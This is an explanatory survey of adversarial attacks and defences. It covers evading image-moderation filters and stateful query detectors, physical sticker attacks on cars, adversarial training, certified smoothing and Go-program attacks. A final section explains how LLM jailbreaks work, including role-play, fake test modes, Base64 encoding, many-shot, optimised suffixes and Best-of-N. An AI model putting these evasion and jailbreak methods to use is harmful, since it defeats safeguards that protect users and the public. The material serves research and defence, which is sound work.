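
Attacking a filter is harder than the total number of queries suggests, because every query on the wrong side of the boundary is an upload that the filter catches. In the paper's tests, at least half of the queries were on that side. On a real platform, an attacker could lose their account after dozens of caught uploads.

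Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of queries the filter catches by approaching the boundary from the allowed side in small steps, so that only the last query is caught. With a thousand possible positions, this takes up to a thousand queries. A binary search takes ten, but the filter catches about five of them. A coarse pass followed by a fine one takes at most about 63 queries, and the filter catches two.

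Researchers tried a version of RayS with this kind of search on a commercial detector of sexual images. The detector caught a median of 79 queries per image, compared with 172 for ordinary RayS. Both figures are for reaching a change of 32/255, four times the usual budget and noticeable to a person. Real services accept only whole brightness levels, so the attacker cannot measure the tiny improvements that these searches rely on in the laboratory.

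Attackers also use yes-or-no feedback of this kind against the safeguard classifiers around language models.

### Attacks on physical objects

An attacker who wants to fool a model through a camera cannot set pixel values directly. They have to print something, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. The camera then photographs the printed object from varying distances and angles, and in varying light. The attacker usually cannot alter the background. Physical attacks therefore tend to make large changes within a small area, such as stickers on a stop sign or printed spectacle frames that mislead a face-recognition system.

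To make the change survive these conditions, the attacker optimises it over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\big].$$

$T$ is a set of random transformations, such as rotations and changes of size or brightness. At each step the attacker draws perhaps 30 of them, computes the gradient through each, and follows the average gradient. A pattern that works from only one angle adds little to the average, so the search favours patterns that work from most angles. The attacker still has to guess the right transformations, and a sticker optimised for daylight may fail at night.

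Files and records have their own constraints. Malware, for example, must still run after the attacker changes it. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that attacks designed for images often produce impossible table entries. A network traffic record might store the protocol as several columns, exactly one of which must be 1, and an image-style attack could set two of them to 0.6 and 0.4. The paper's testing tool gives an attack less credit for such examples, because counting them fully would make a model look easier to fool than it is.

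### Traffic signs on real cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sticker attacks on four recent car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three attacks meant to stop a car from detecting a sign, made a version of each with two substitute detectors, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park.

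The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both against the stop sign on the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer to other models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one major reason for the gap. Three of the four cars remembered a sign they had detected until they drove past it, even when the researchers had hidden it for a minute, so a hiding attack must work during the whole approach. If it has a 50 percent chance in each of five stretches of road, it succeeds overall with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3 percent. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work in only one stretch, so with the same odds it succeeds about 97 percent of the time.

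Distance matters for the same reason. Even with white-box access, one of the sticker attacks hid the sign in nearly every video frame at 20 to 30 metres but in only 10 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8 percent over all distances, but Wang and colleagues put it at 6.6 percent after allowing for memory.

Memory cannot explain all the failures, though. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the car that the stickers fooled had memory. Poor transfer to an unfamiliar detector is probably a large part of the explanation. Still, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

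### Image moderation and fraud

Simple changes can fool a model where optimised ones are impractical. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested image-moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI on 1,000 pornographic images. They applied ordinary edits such as blurring, noise and colour changes, without using gradients or feedback from the services. They defined attack success rate as the share of images that a service first flagged and then passed after the edit.

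Inverting the colours got 44 percent of flagged images past one service, and 6 and 8 percent past the other two. Adding random black and white specks worked on 30 to 46 percent, with the altered image required to keep a structural similarity score of at least 0.6 with the original, where 1 means identical. That limit allowed much more visible changes than a budget of 8/255. Someone evading moderation can make visible changes as long as viewers can still tell what the image shows.

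The rates depend partly on how Alecci and colleagues defined a flag, since two of the services return labels or likelihoods and leave the decision to the customer. They also vary with the type of image. Inverting the colours worked on 8 percent of the pornographic images at one service but on 35 percent of a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm images.

Criminals seem to prefer simple methods too. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. The sample would exclude any attack that the detector had misclassified with high confidence. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, with methods including masks,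 deepfakes and photographs of other people.

### Defences against repeated queries

A service can make these attacks harder by returning only labels, without scores. In Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attacks, this raised the median number of queries from 11,550 to 2.7 million and lowered the success rate from 99.2 to 90 percent. Returning only the top label and its score raised the median to 49,624. Hiding scores gives much less protection against untargeted attacks, because the RayS attack needs only a few hundred labels. It also removes information that honest customers may want. A service can also add random noise to the scores, as *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes, but noise too small to change the top label has no effect on an attacker who uses only labels.

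Rate limits work best against attacks that need the most queries. At 100 queries a day, the 122,880-query attack would take more than three years, but 328 queries would take four days. An attacker can also spread the queries over more accounts. Suspending an account after a few of its uploads are caught is a stronger measure, and Debenedetti and colleagues designed their search to avoid it.

Both kinds of query attack send long runs of nearly identical images, which a service can look for. An early detector compared each query with the same account's earlier queries and banned accounts that sent too many similar ones, so attackers could evade it by spreading their queries over several accounts. Blacklight keeps one store for all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, computes short codes (hashes) from many segments of the image, and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. If a new query shares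 too many codes with a stored one, Blacklight rejects it. Its designers reported that no attack they tried succeeded. They estimated that if the store were cleared once a day, an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an adaptive attack that beats Blacklight and three similar systems, which reject queries that are too similar to each other. The attacker first uses rejections to learn how different the queries must be, then makes the random changes and steps of an ordinary attack just large enough to pass. If the system still rejects a query, the attacker draws another. The best versions raised attack success rates from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent on several datasets.

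These detectors still catch attackers who don't adapt. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight detected 95 to 100 percent of runs of existing label-only attacks. A newer detector, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), did not stop Feng and colleagues' attack but forced it to add a lot of noise to the image. Its developers argue that this defeats the purpose of the attack. That is true where the image must look unaltered, but less so for moderation, where a noisy image may be good enough. No detector of repeated queries can catch a transfer attack that succeeds on its first query.

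## Which defences against adversarial examples hold, and at what cost?

Monitoring for suspicious queries doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model, so the model itself has to resist adversarial examples. Adversarial training has held up best, but it makes a network less accurate on ordinary images and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Randomised smoothing gives provable guarantees, but only against small changes. Most other proposed defences have failed once someone attacked them properly.

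### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of the training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which the developer approximates with PGD, and the outer minimisation is the developer's own.

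For each batch of labelled images, the developer moves every image to a random point within the budget and runs perhaps 10 steps of PGD against the network's current weights. The developer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels. Each batch needs fresh attacks because the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the network after its weights change.

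Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. With 10 attack steps, an update therefore needs about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one, so a training run that would normally take one day takes about 11 days.

The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the altered image that produces that maximum. The theorem applies only if the attack finds the true maximum. If the attack used in training is weak, the network learns to resist only that attack.

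### Accuracy under attack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes the Square Attack and two refinements of PGD. The leaderboard lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. WideResNet is a common image classifier design, and the two numbers after the name give its depth and width.

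| Network and year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | none | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | real photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
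| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The last network in the table still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). It misclassifies about one image in sixteen without an attack and about one in four under attack.

On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. A copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the best network at 78.62 percent clean accuracy and 59.68 percent robust accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50, a smaller and older design, has 76.52 percent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

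The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network is the best evidence that adversarial training works. They measured 45.8 percent with their own attack in 2017, and years of stronger attacks have only reduced it to 44.04 percent. The robust accuracy of many other defences from that period has since fallen close to zero.

Versions of adversarial training that need less compute are nearly as robust as the original. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) computes the gradients for the attack and for the weight update in the same backward pass, and reaches 41.47 percent on the leaderboard. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020) uses a single FGSM step from a random start, and reaches 43.21 percent with a smaller network. But partway through one-step training, a network can suddenly become good at resisting one-step attacks and lose its resistance to PGD.

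### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The leaderboard makes it hard to see how much accuracy a developer gives up, because it has only one ordinary network for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. With a smaller budget on CIFAR-10, an $L_2$ change of 0.5, the gap was 3.5 points.

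These averages include many old networks, so they overstate the accuracy lost with the best current methods. The top robust CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary one in the table, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images, so this comparison understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data is 99.5 percent accurate, and the top robust network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as that classifier on unaltered images.

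Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued this in 2019 using an artificial problem, illustrated here with made-up numbers. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, which matches the label 95 percent of the time. It also has 2,500 faint features, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

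One faint feature is barely better than a guess. Averaging all 2,500 shrinks the noise to 0.02 while the signal remains 0.1, so the average almost always has the right sign. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2 can shift every faint feature by 0.2 towards the wrong label, and the average then almost always has the wrong sign. The strong feature can't change sign within that budget, so a robust classifier must rely on it and is limited to 95 percent accuracy. Without attacks, a classifier that also uses the faint features could be right nearly every time.

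These faint features are the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in real photographs. It is less clear that real photographs force the same choice, because people label them accurately without using such patterns. The table suggests that part of the lost accuracy comes from a shortage of data. Between 2020 and 2023, clean accuracy for the same network design rose by eight points, while robust accuracy rose by more than thirteen.

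A developer can also recover some accuracy on clean images by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, one such combination, has 95.19 percent clean accuracy and 69.71 percent robust accuracy on RobustBench. That is 1.5 points higher on clean images and 4 points lower under attack than the top network.

### More data and larger networks

Robust training needs more data than ordinary training. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps raising robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on new ones. Extra images delay this drop. In the two 2020 rows of the table, which come from one paper and use the same network design, extra images added 8.7 points of robust accuracy.

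CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now train an image generator on them and use it to make millions more. The quality of the generator matters more than the number of images. A WideResNet-70-16 trained in 2023 with 50 million images from a better generator had robust accuracy 4.6 points higher than one trained in 2021 with 100 million. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.31 percent with 20 million of the newer images and 63.38 percent with 100 million of the older ones. Other details of the training also changed, so the better generator may not account for the whole gain.

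Larger networks are more robust, but with diminishing returns. In 2021, one team trained three sizes of network with the same million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 60.73 percent for WideResNet-28-10, 64.20 percent for WideResNet-70-16 and 64.58 percent for WideResNet-106-16. On ImageNet, much of the improvement has come from better designs. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 has 34.96 percent robust accuracy, about 25 points less than the current best network, which uses the much larger Swin-L design.

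Scale is unlikely to make models fully robust. The best CIFAR-10 run used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, according to Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. It beat the 2023 record by three points, using six times as many synthetic images and a larger network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a prediction that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent. Some of the remaining 10 percent are images that the attack has changed so much that people misclassify them too. A budget of 8/255 can sometimes do this to images only 32 pixels wide, so 100 percent is not a sensible target.

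### Attacks the training left out

An adversarially trained network can be much less robust to changes unlike those it was trained on. Scionis and colleagues tested networks from the leaderboard, including a CIFAR-10 network trained against $L_\infty$ changes. It kept 67.8 percent accuracy against such changes and 70.3 percent under an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, but only 10.4 percent under an $L_1$ budget of 12. The $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so this attacker could turn about a dozen of the image's 3,072 values from black to white. In training, no value had moved by more than 8/255.

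Two ImageNet networks trained against $L_\infty$ changes of 4/255 were less accurate under $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 3 than under $L_\infty$ attacks. Accuracy fell from 39.6 to 1.6 percent for a network from 2020, and from 53.1 to 27.5 percent for one from 2023.

Training against several norms at once spreads the protection more evenly. A CIFAR-10 network trained on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ changes had 40.3, 58.9 and 36.0 percent accuracy against them, respectively. Compared with the network trained only on $L_\infty$, its accuracy is about four times as high against $L_1$ changes and little more than half as high against $L_\infty$ changes. It is an older and smaller network, so the mixed training does not explain the whole difference.

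Real attackers are not limited by any of these norms. They can rotate an image, or shift its hue while leaving its brightness alone. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even for models whose average accuracy over all the attacks had improved.

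Robustness also weakens when images come from a different source than the training data. *OODRobustBench* (Li) shows this across 706 robust models. Models with higher robust accuracy on images from the training source also had higher robust accuracy on images from other sources, and the relationship was nearly linear. Extending that line suggests that existing methods will not reach high robustness on images from other sources, however well they do on the standard test.

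### Randomised smoothing

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracy figures above. A certificate would still hold, because it is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given input. Randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a tight robustness guarantee in 2019, produces certificates for networks of any size.

The method turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one. The developer makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of every copy, and classifies each copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. If that label's true share of the votes is at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, no change with an $L_2$ length below

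$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It gives the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of the distribution lies.

The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The worst case is a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the change. In this case, a change of length $r$ lowers the majority share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, and $R$ is the length at which this share reaches one half.

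If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.64. A change of length 0.5 could cut the majority share to 61 percent at worst, so the answer would stay the same. At length 0.64 the share could fall to 50 percent, so the guarantee no longer holds.

This radius is small for CIFAR-10 images. The standard $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an $L_2$ length of up to 1.74, so the certificate does not cover the full budget. It does cover any change of up to 2/255 per value, because changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a length of 0.43. Changing them all by 3/255 gives a length of 0.65, just outside the radius. On an ImageNet input with about 150,000 values, the same radius covers less than half a brightness level per value if every value changes.

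Covering a length of 1.74 with the same noise would require $p$ to be at least 0.99975, so no more than one noisy copy in about 4,000 could get a different label. The developer can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so the formula uses a lower bound that holds with, say, 99.9 percent confidence. Establishing 0.99975 at that confidence would take about 27,000 noisy copies, all with the same label. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which limits $R$ to about $3.8\sigma$ even if every copy gets the same label.

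More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives figures for DensePure, a leading method at the time, which removes the noise before classifying. On ImageNet, DensePure gave an answer that was both correct and certified for 77.8 percent of images at a radius of 0.5 and 54.6 percent at 1.5. These percentages are its certified accuracy. (The essay divides both radii by 255, which must be a mistake, since an $L_2$ change of 0.5/255 is smaller than a change of one brightness level in one colour value of one pixel.) Its accuracy on clean images was 84 percent, compared with 91 percent for the best ordinary classifier.

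A certificate covers one input, one norm and one radius $R$. Within that radius it holds against every attacker, even one with the weights and unlimited computing power, apart from the small chance that the noise sample used to compute it was misleading. It does not guarantee that the answer is right, so a smoothed classifier can certify the label "dog" for a picture of a cat. It also does not cover a rotated photograph or a sticker on a sign, which usually changes the image by far more than $R$. An input without a certificate may still be robust, because the developer may have failed to prove it.

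Other methods certify $L_\infty$ changes directly by calculating the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. One such CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24 percent at 8/255. The best known attack leaves it with 32.64 percent, so a better attack could lower its accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73 percent. These proofs also depend on the software that checks them, and Talluri cites a test that found bugs in three established verification programs.

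### Purification and detection

Purification tries to clean the input before the classifier receives it. In the most popular version, the developer adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's change, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The classifier needs no adversarial training. The FAR.AI essay reports that DiffPure, one such method, gets 74 percent accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 43 percent on images attacked under an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

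Diffusion purification is vulnerable because the purifier and classifier form one longer network, which an attacker with the weights can attack as a whole. This network is hard to test because it has many steps and gives a different result each time. Early evaluations used approximate gradients and too few random runs, so they overstated the defence's strength. Talluri reports that the defence collapsed when Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly in 2025, even when the defender purified the image several times and took a majority vote.

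DensePure also adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, but its certificates remain valid because the smoothing proof relies only on the vote count and makes no assumption about how well anyone can attack the network.

Additions to robust networks can also appear to help until an attack accounts for them. MeanSparse adds a step that suppresses small variations in an adversarially trained network's internal values. It raised the top CIFAR-10 network's AutoAttack score from 73.71 to 75.28 percent, but an attack that handles the extra step properly lowered the score to 73.10 percent, slightly below that of the network without the addition.

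Habibi and colleagues report 76.63 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without adversarial examples, compared with 71.29 percent for DiffPure. The network's internal units behave like coupled oscillators, and each run starts from a random state. Neither number belongs in the RobustBench ranking, because the attack has to average over the randomness, in this case with 20 draws per step. Habibi and colleagues also tried transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks, which helps rule out the most common kind of false result. Still, randomised defences have a poor record, and outside researchers need to try to break this one.

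A detector tries to reject altered images without changing the classifier. It fails because an attacker who knows about the detector can add its output to the loss and search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors in 2017, largely with attacks of this kind.

Florian Tramèr later proved that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Suppose a detector and classifier together accept every clean image, and either reject or correctly label any image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a clean one. Someone could then use them to build a classifier that is robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image, the new classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the clean original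 is within $\varepsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. The label is correct because the image found is within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

The search would take far too long to run, so this doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. But it does help an engineer judge claims about them. A detector that reliably catches $L_\infty$ changes of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier robust at 8/255, so a detector with an effective accuracy far above 74 percent at 16/255 would also be a breakthrough in classification.

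### Go-playing programs

These weaknesses might disappear once systems become good enough at their tasks. Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, is a favourable place to test this because the best programs play far better than any human. Developers train them through games against an opponent, so they are trained to resist an adversary. The programs also search through possible continuations before each move, which should catch mistakes that a neural network makes alone.

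In 2022, a team that included FAR.AI researchers trained an attacking program against KataGo, a leading Go program with public weights. The attacker used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo and won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version. It kept winning games even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. The attacker also won some games against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

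The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo with what the researchers call a cyclic attack. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the loss of so many stones decides the game. Strong human players have learned the attack and beaten top programs with it.

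In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new attacker against each. The developers of the Go program KataGo had already added hand-made cyclic positions to its training, but a new attacker beat the updated version in 91 percent of games. Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the last attacker still won 81 percent of games.

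Another defence was to change the type of network. KataGo's network processes the board through small local windows, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that spans much of the board. A program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, still lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker trained against it. This result counts against the idea that local windows caused the weakness. It does not show how well a transformer would do with training against cyclic attacks, because this program had none.

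The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because they depend on how long each attacker trained and how far each program searched. Some defences stopped the attacks their developers already knew about. Most of the new attacks that won reliably were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to handle particular rings but not how to judge whether a ring is safe.

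## How do jailbreaks work, and which safeguards stop them?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Like the defences of the Go programs, this training works best on attacks similar to those the developers anticipated. A user who is refused can reword the request, disguise it, or resend it with small changes until one version gets through.

### Why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks. They called the first "competing objectives". A chatbot first learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse some of them. A jailbreak can make the earlier objectives conflict with the last one.

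In one attack by Wei and colleagues, the user makes a forbidden request and also asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeable phrase. Developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions like the one about the opening phrase. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model tends to answer the request. When they replaced the phrase with "Hello!", the attack on GPT-4 stopped working. Another attack forbade the usual wording of refusals, and it failed when they reversed the rules. These controls suggest that the attacks worked because the added instructions conflicted with the model's safety training, not just because the prompts were long or strange.

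The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses much less data than pretraining, and less varied data, so the model has abilities that its safety training never covered. GPT-4 could read Base64, a code that rewrites text as letters and digits, and it answered forbidden requests written in that code. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, and doing both worked best.

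Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. Attacks built on the two causes succeeded on all 32. The success rate was above 96 percent over these and a further 317 requests. They counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, without checking its accuracy.

The explanation of the Base64 result is an inference, because outsiders can't inspect these models' training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a hypothesis. The second cause implies that two disguises a model resists separately may work together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested combined attacks for this reason and reports that the results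 support the hypothesis.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers train the model to do, and a larger model may also learn more codes and languages that its safety training misses. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### The main classes of jailbreak

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as a character with no restrictions. In a reframing jailbreak, the user gives the request a different stated purpose, such as writing a scene in a novel, teaching a lesson, or running a test as an authorised employee. Both mostly exploit competing objectives.

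These old methods still work on some recent models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. The model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but a prompt that imitates a developer's test mode succeeded every time. Someone had posted that prompt on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. Two other attacks each succeeded 99.6 percent of the time. One falsely claimed special authorisation. The other used a feature of the developer interface to write the start of the model's reply, which is a more direct way to force an agreeable opening.

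Encoding attacks hide the request with ciphers, rare languages, synonyms or split words. The disguise often makes the model worse at the task. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this for two attacks that scattered a request across a longer text and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. The difference suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find a disguise that hurts performance less.

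Gradual, multi-turn attacks begin with harmless questions and move towards the forbidden one in small steps. A related method, decomposition, splits a harmful task into questions that look innocent separately, and the attacker then combines the answers. In June 2026 a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a mixture of methods. These included decomposition, look-alike letters from other alphabets, long conversations and fictional or academic framing, according to *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) on the Japanese technology site @IT. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported. Decomposition makes such disputes hard to settle, because each answer may be harmless and the harm depends on what the attacker can assemble from them.

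A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, and then asks the real question. Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, and enough examples can outweigh the training to refuse. The attack became practical when models began to accept very long prompts.

Optimised suffixes are the closest equivalent of PGD for text. The attacker adds a string of tokens $s$ to the request and searches for the string that minimises

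$$-\log p(\text{agreeable opening} \mid \text{request} + s).$$

At each step the attacker uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps, tries them, and keeps the best one. This requires the weights of some model, but a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N jailbreaking relies only on random changes and repeated attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and randomly altered each one, for example by scrambling some letters and capitalising others. They sent each version to the model, used a second model to grade the reply, and continued until a reply was harmful or they had tried 10,000 versions of the request. A request counted as broken if any version produced relevant harmful information.

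The attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests to GPT-4o, 78 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unaltered, had succeeded 0.6 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Trying one hundred altered versions of each request was enough to succeed on half the requests to GPT-4o, for a total cost of $9. The method also worked with images of text in varying fonts and colours, and with recordings altered in speed, pitch and background noise.

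Much of the effect comes from the random changes. Sending 500 altered versions of a text request was 3.5 to 22 times as successful as sending the unaltered request 500 times. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20 percent of the time. Most of the successful prompts therefore worked by luck and are of limited use to someone who needs reliable answers to many questions.

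The success rate rises slowly as the number of attempts $N$ grows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41 percent after 100 attempts. If every request were equally easy to break, it would have passed 99 percent after 1,000. It was only 78 percent after 10,000, so some requests must be far harder to break than others. The easy ones fall early, and the average then depends on the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve with a power law,

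$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where ASR is the share of requests broken. A curve through the two Claude figures has $b \approx 0.28$. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the left-hand side by about 1.9, which gives 62 percent after 1,000 attempts and 88 percent after 100,000.

This lets a tester estimate how often an attacker with more resources would succeed. Forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts missed the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts by 4.6 percentage points on average, though they were consistently too low for the models that were jailbroken most often.

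*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that it becomes exponential at large $N$, which would make a patient attacker more dangerous than the power law predicts. *Escaping Alignment* attributes the change to small test sets. With only 159 requests, a long enough attack leaves just the few hardest, and the curve then follows their individual probabilities. The data give some support to a forecast for ten times as many attempts, but very little to one for a thousand times as many.

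### Refusal training and circuit breakers

Refusal training stops people who simply ask for harmful information, but it does much less against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreak attempts that sought chemical weapons information and had worked on a model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with refusal training as its only protection, blocked 14 percent of them.

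Circuit breakers act on the model's internal state instead of its willingness to comply. The developer trains the model so that its internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes for each token) move away from their original values on harmful text but stay close to them on ordinary text. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, this training diverts its representations and the answer tends to break down. The defence doesn't have to recognise the jailbreak, because it responds to what the model is writing.

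*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) compared this with a simpler method that only reads the representations and halts the output when they look harmful. It also found that leaving out the training examples that preserve ordinary refusals made the model more robust but less capable.

Circuit breakers make attacks harder but don't prevent them. Best-of-N succeeded on 52 percent of requests to a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, compared with 94 percent on a similar Llama model without them. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports an attack that broke the defence every time by altering the model's input vectors, which requires access to the weights.

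### Rapid response

A developer can also accept that some jailbreaks will work and try to fix each one quickly. In this approach, called rapid response, the developer watches for new jailbreaks, generates many variations from the few examples found, and trains a filter on them.

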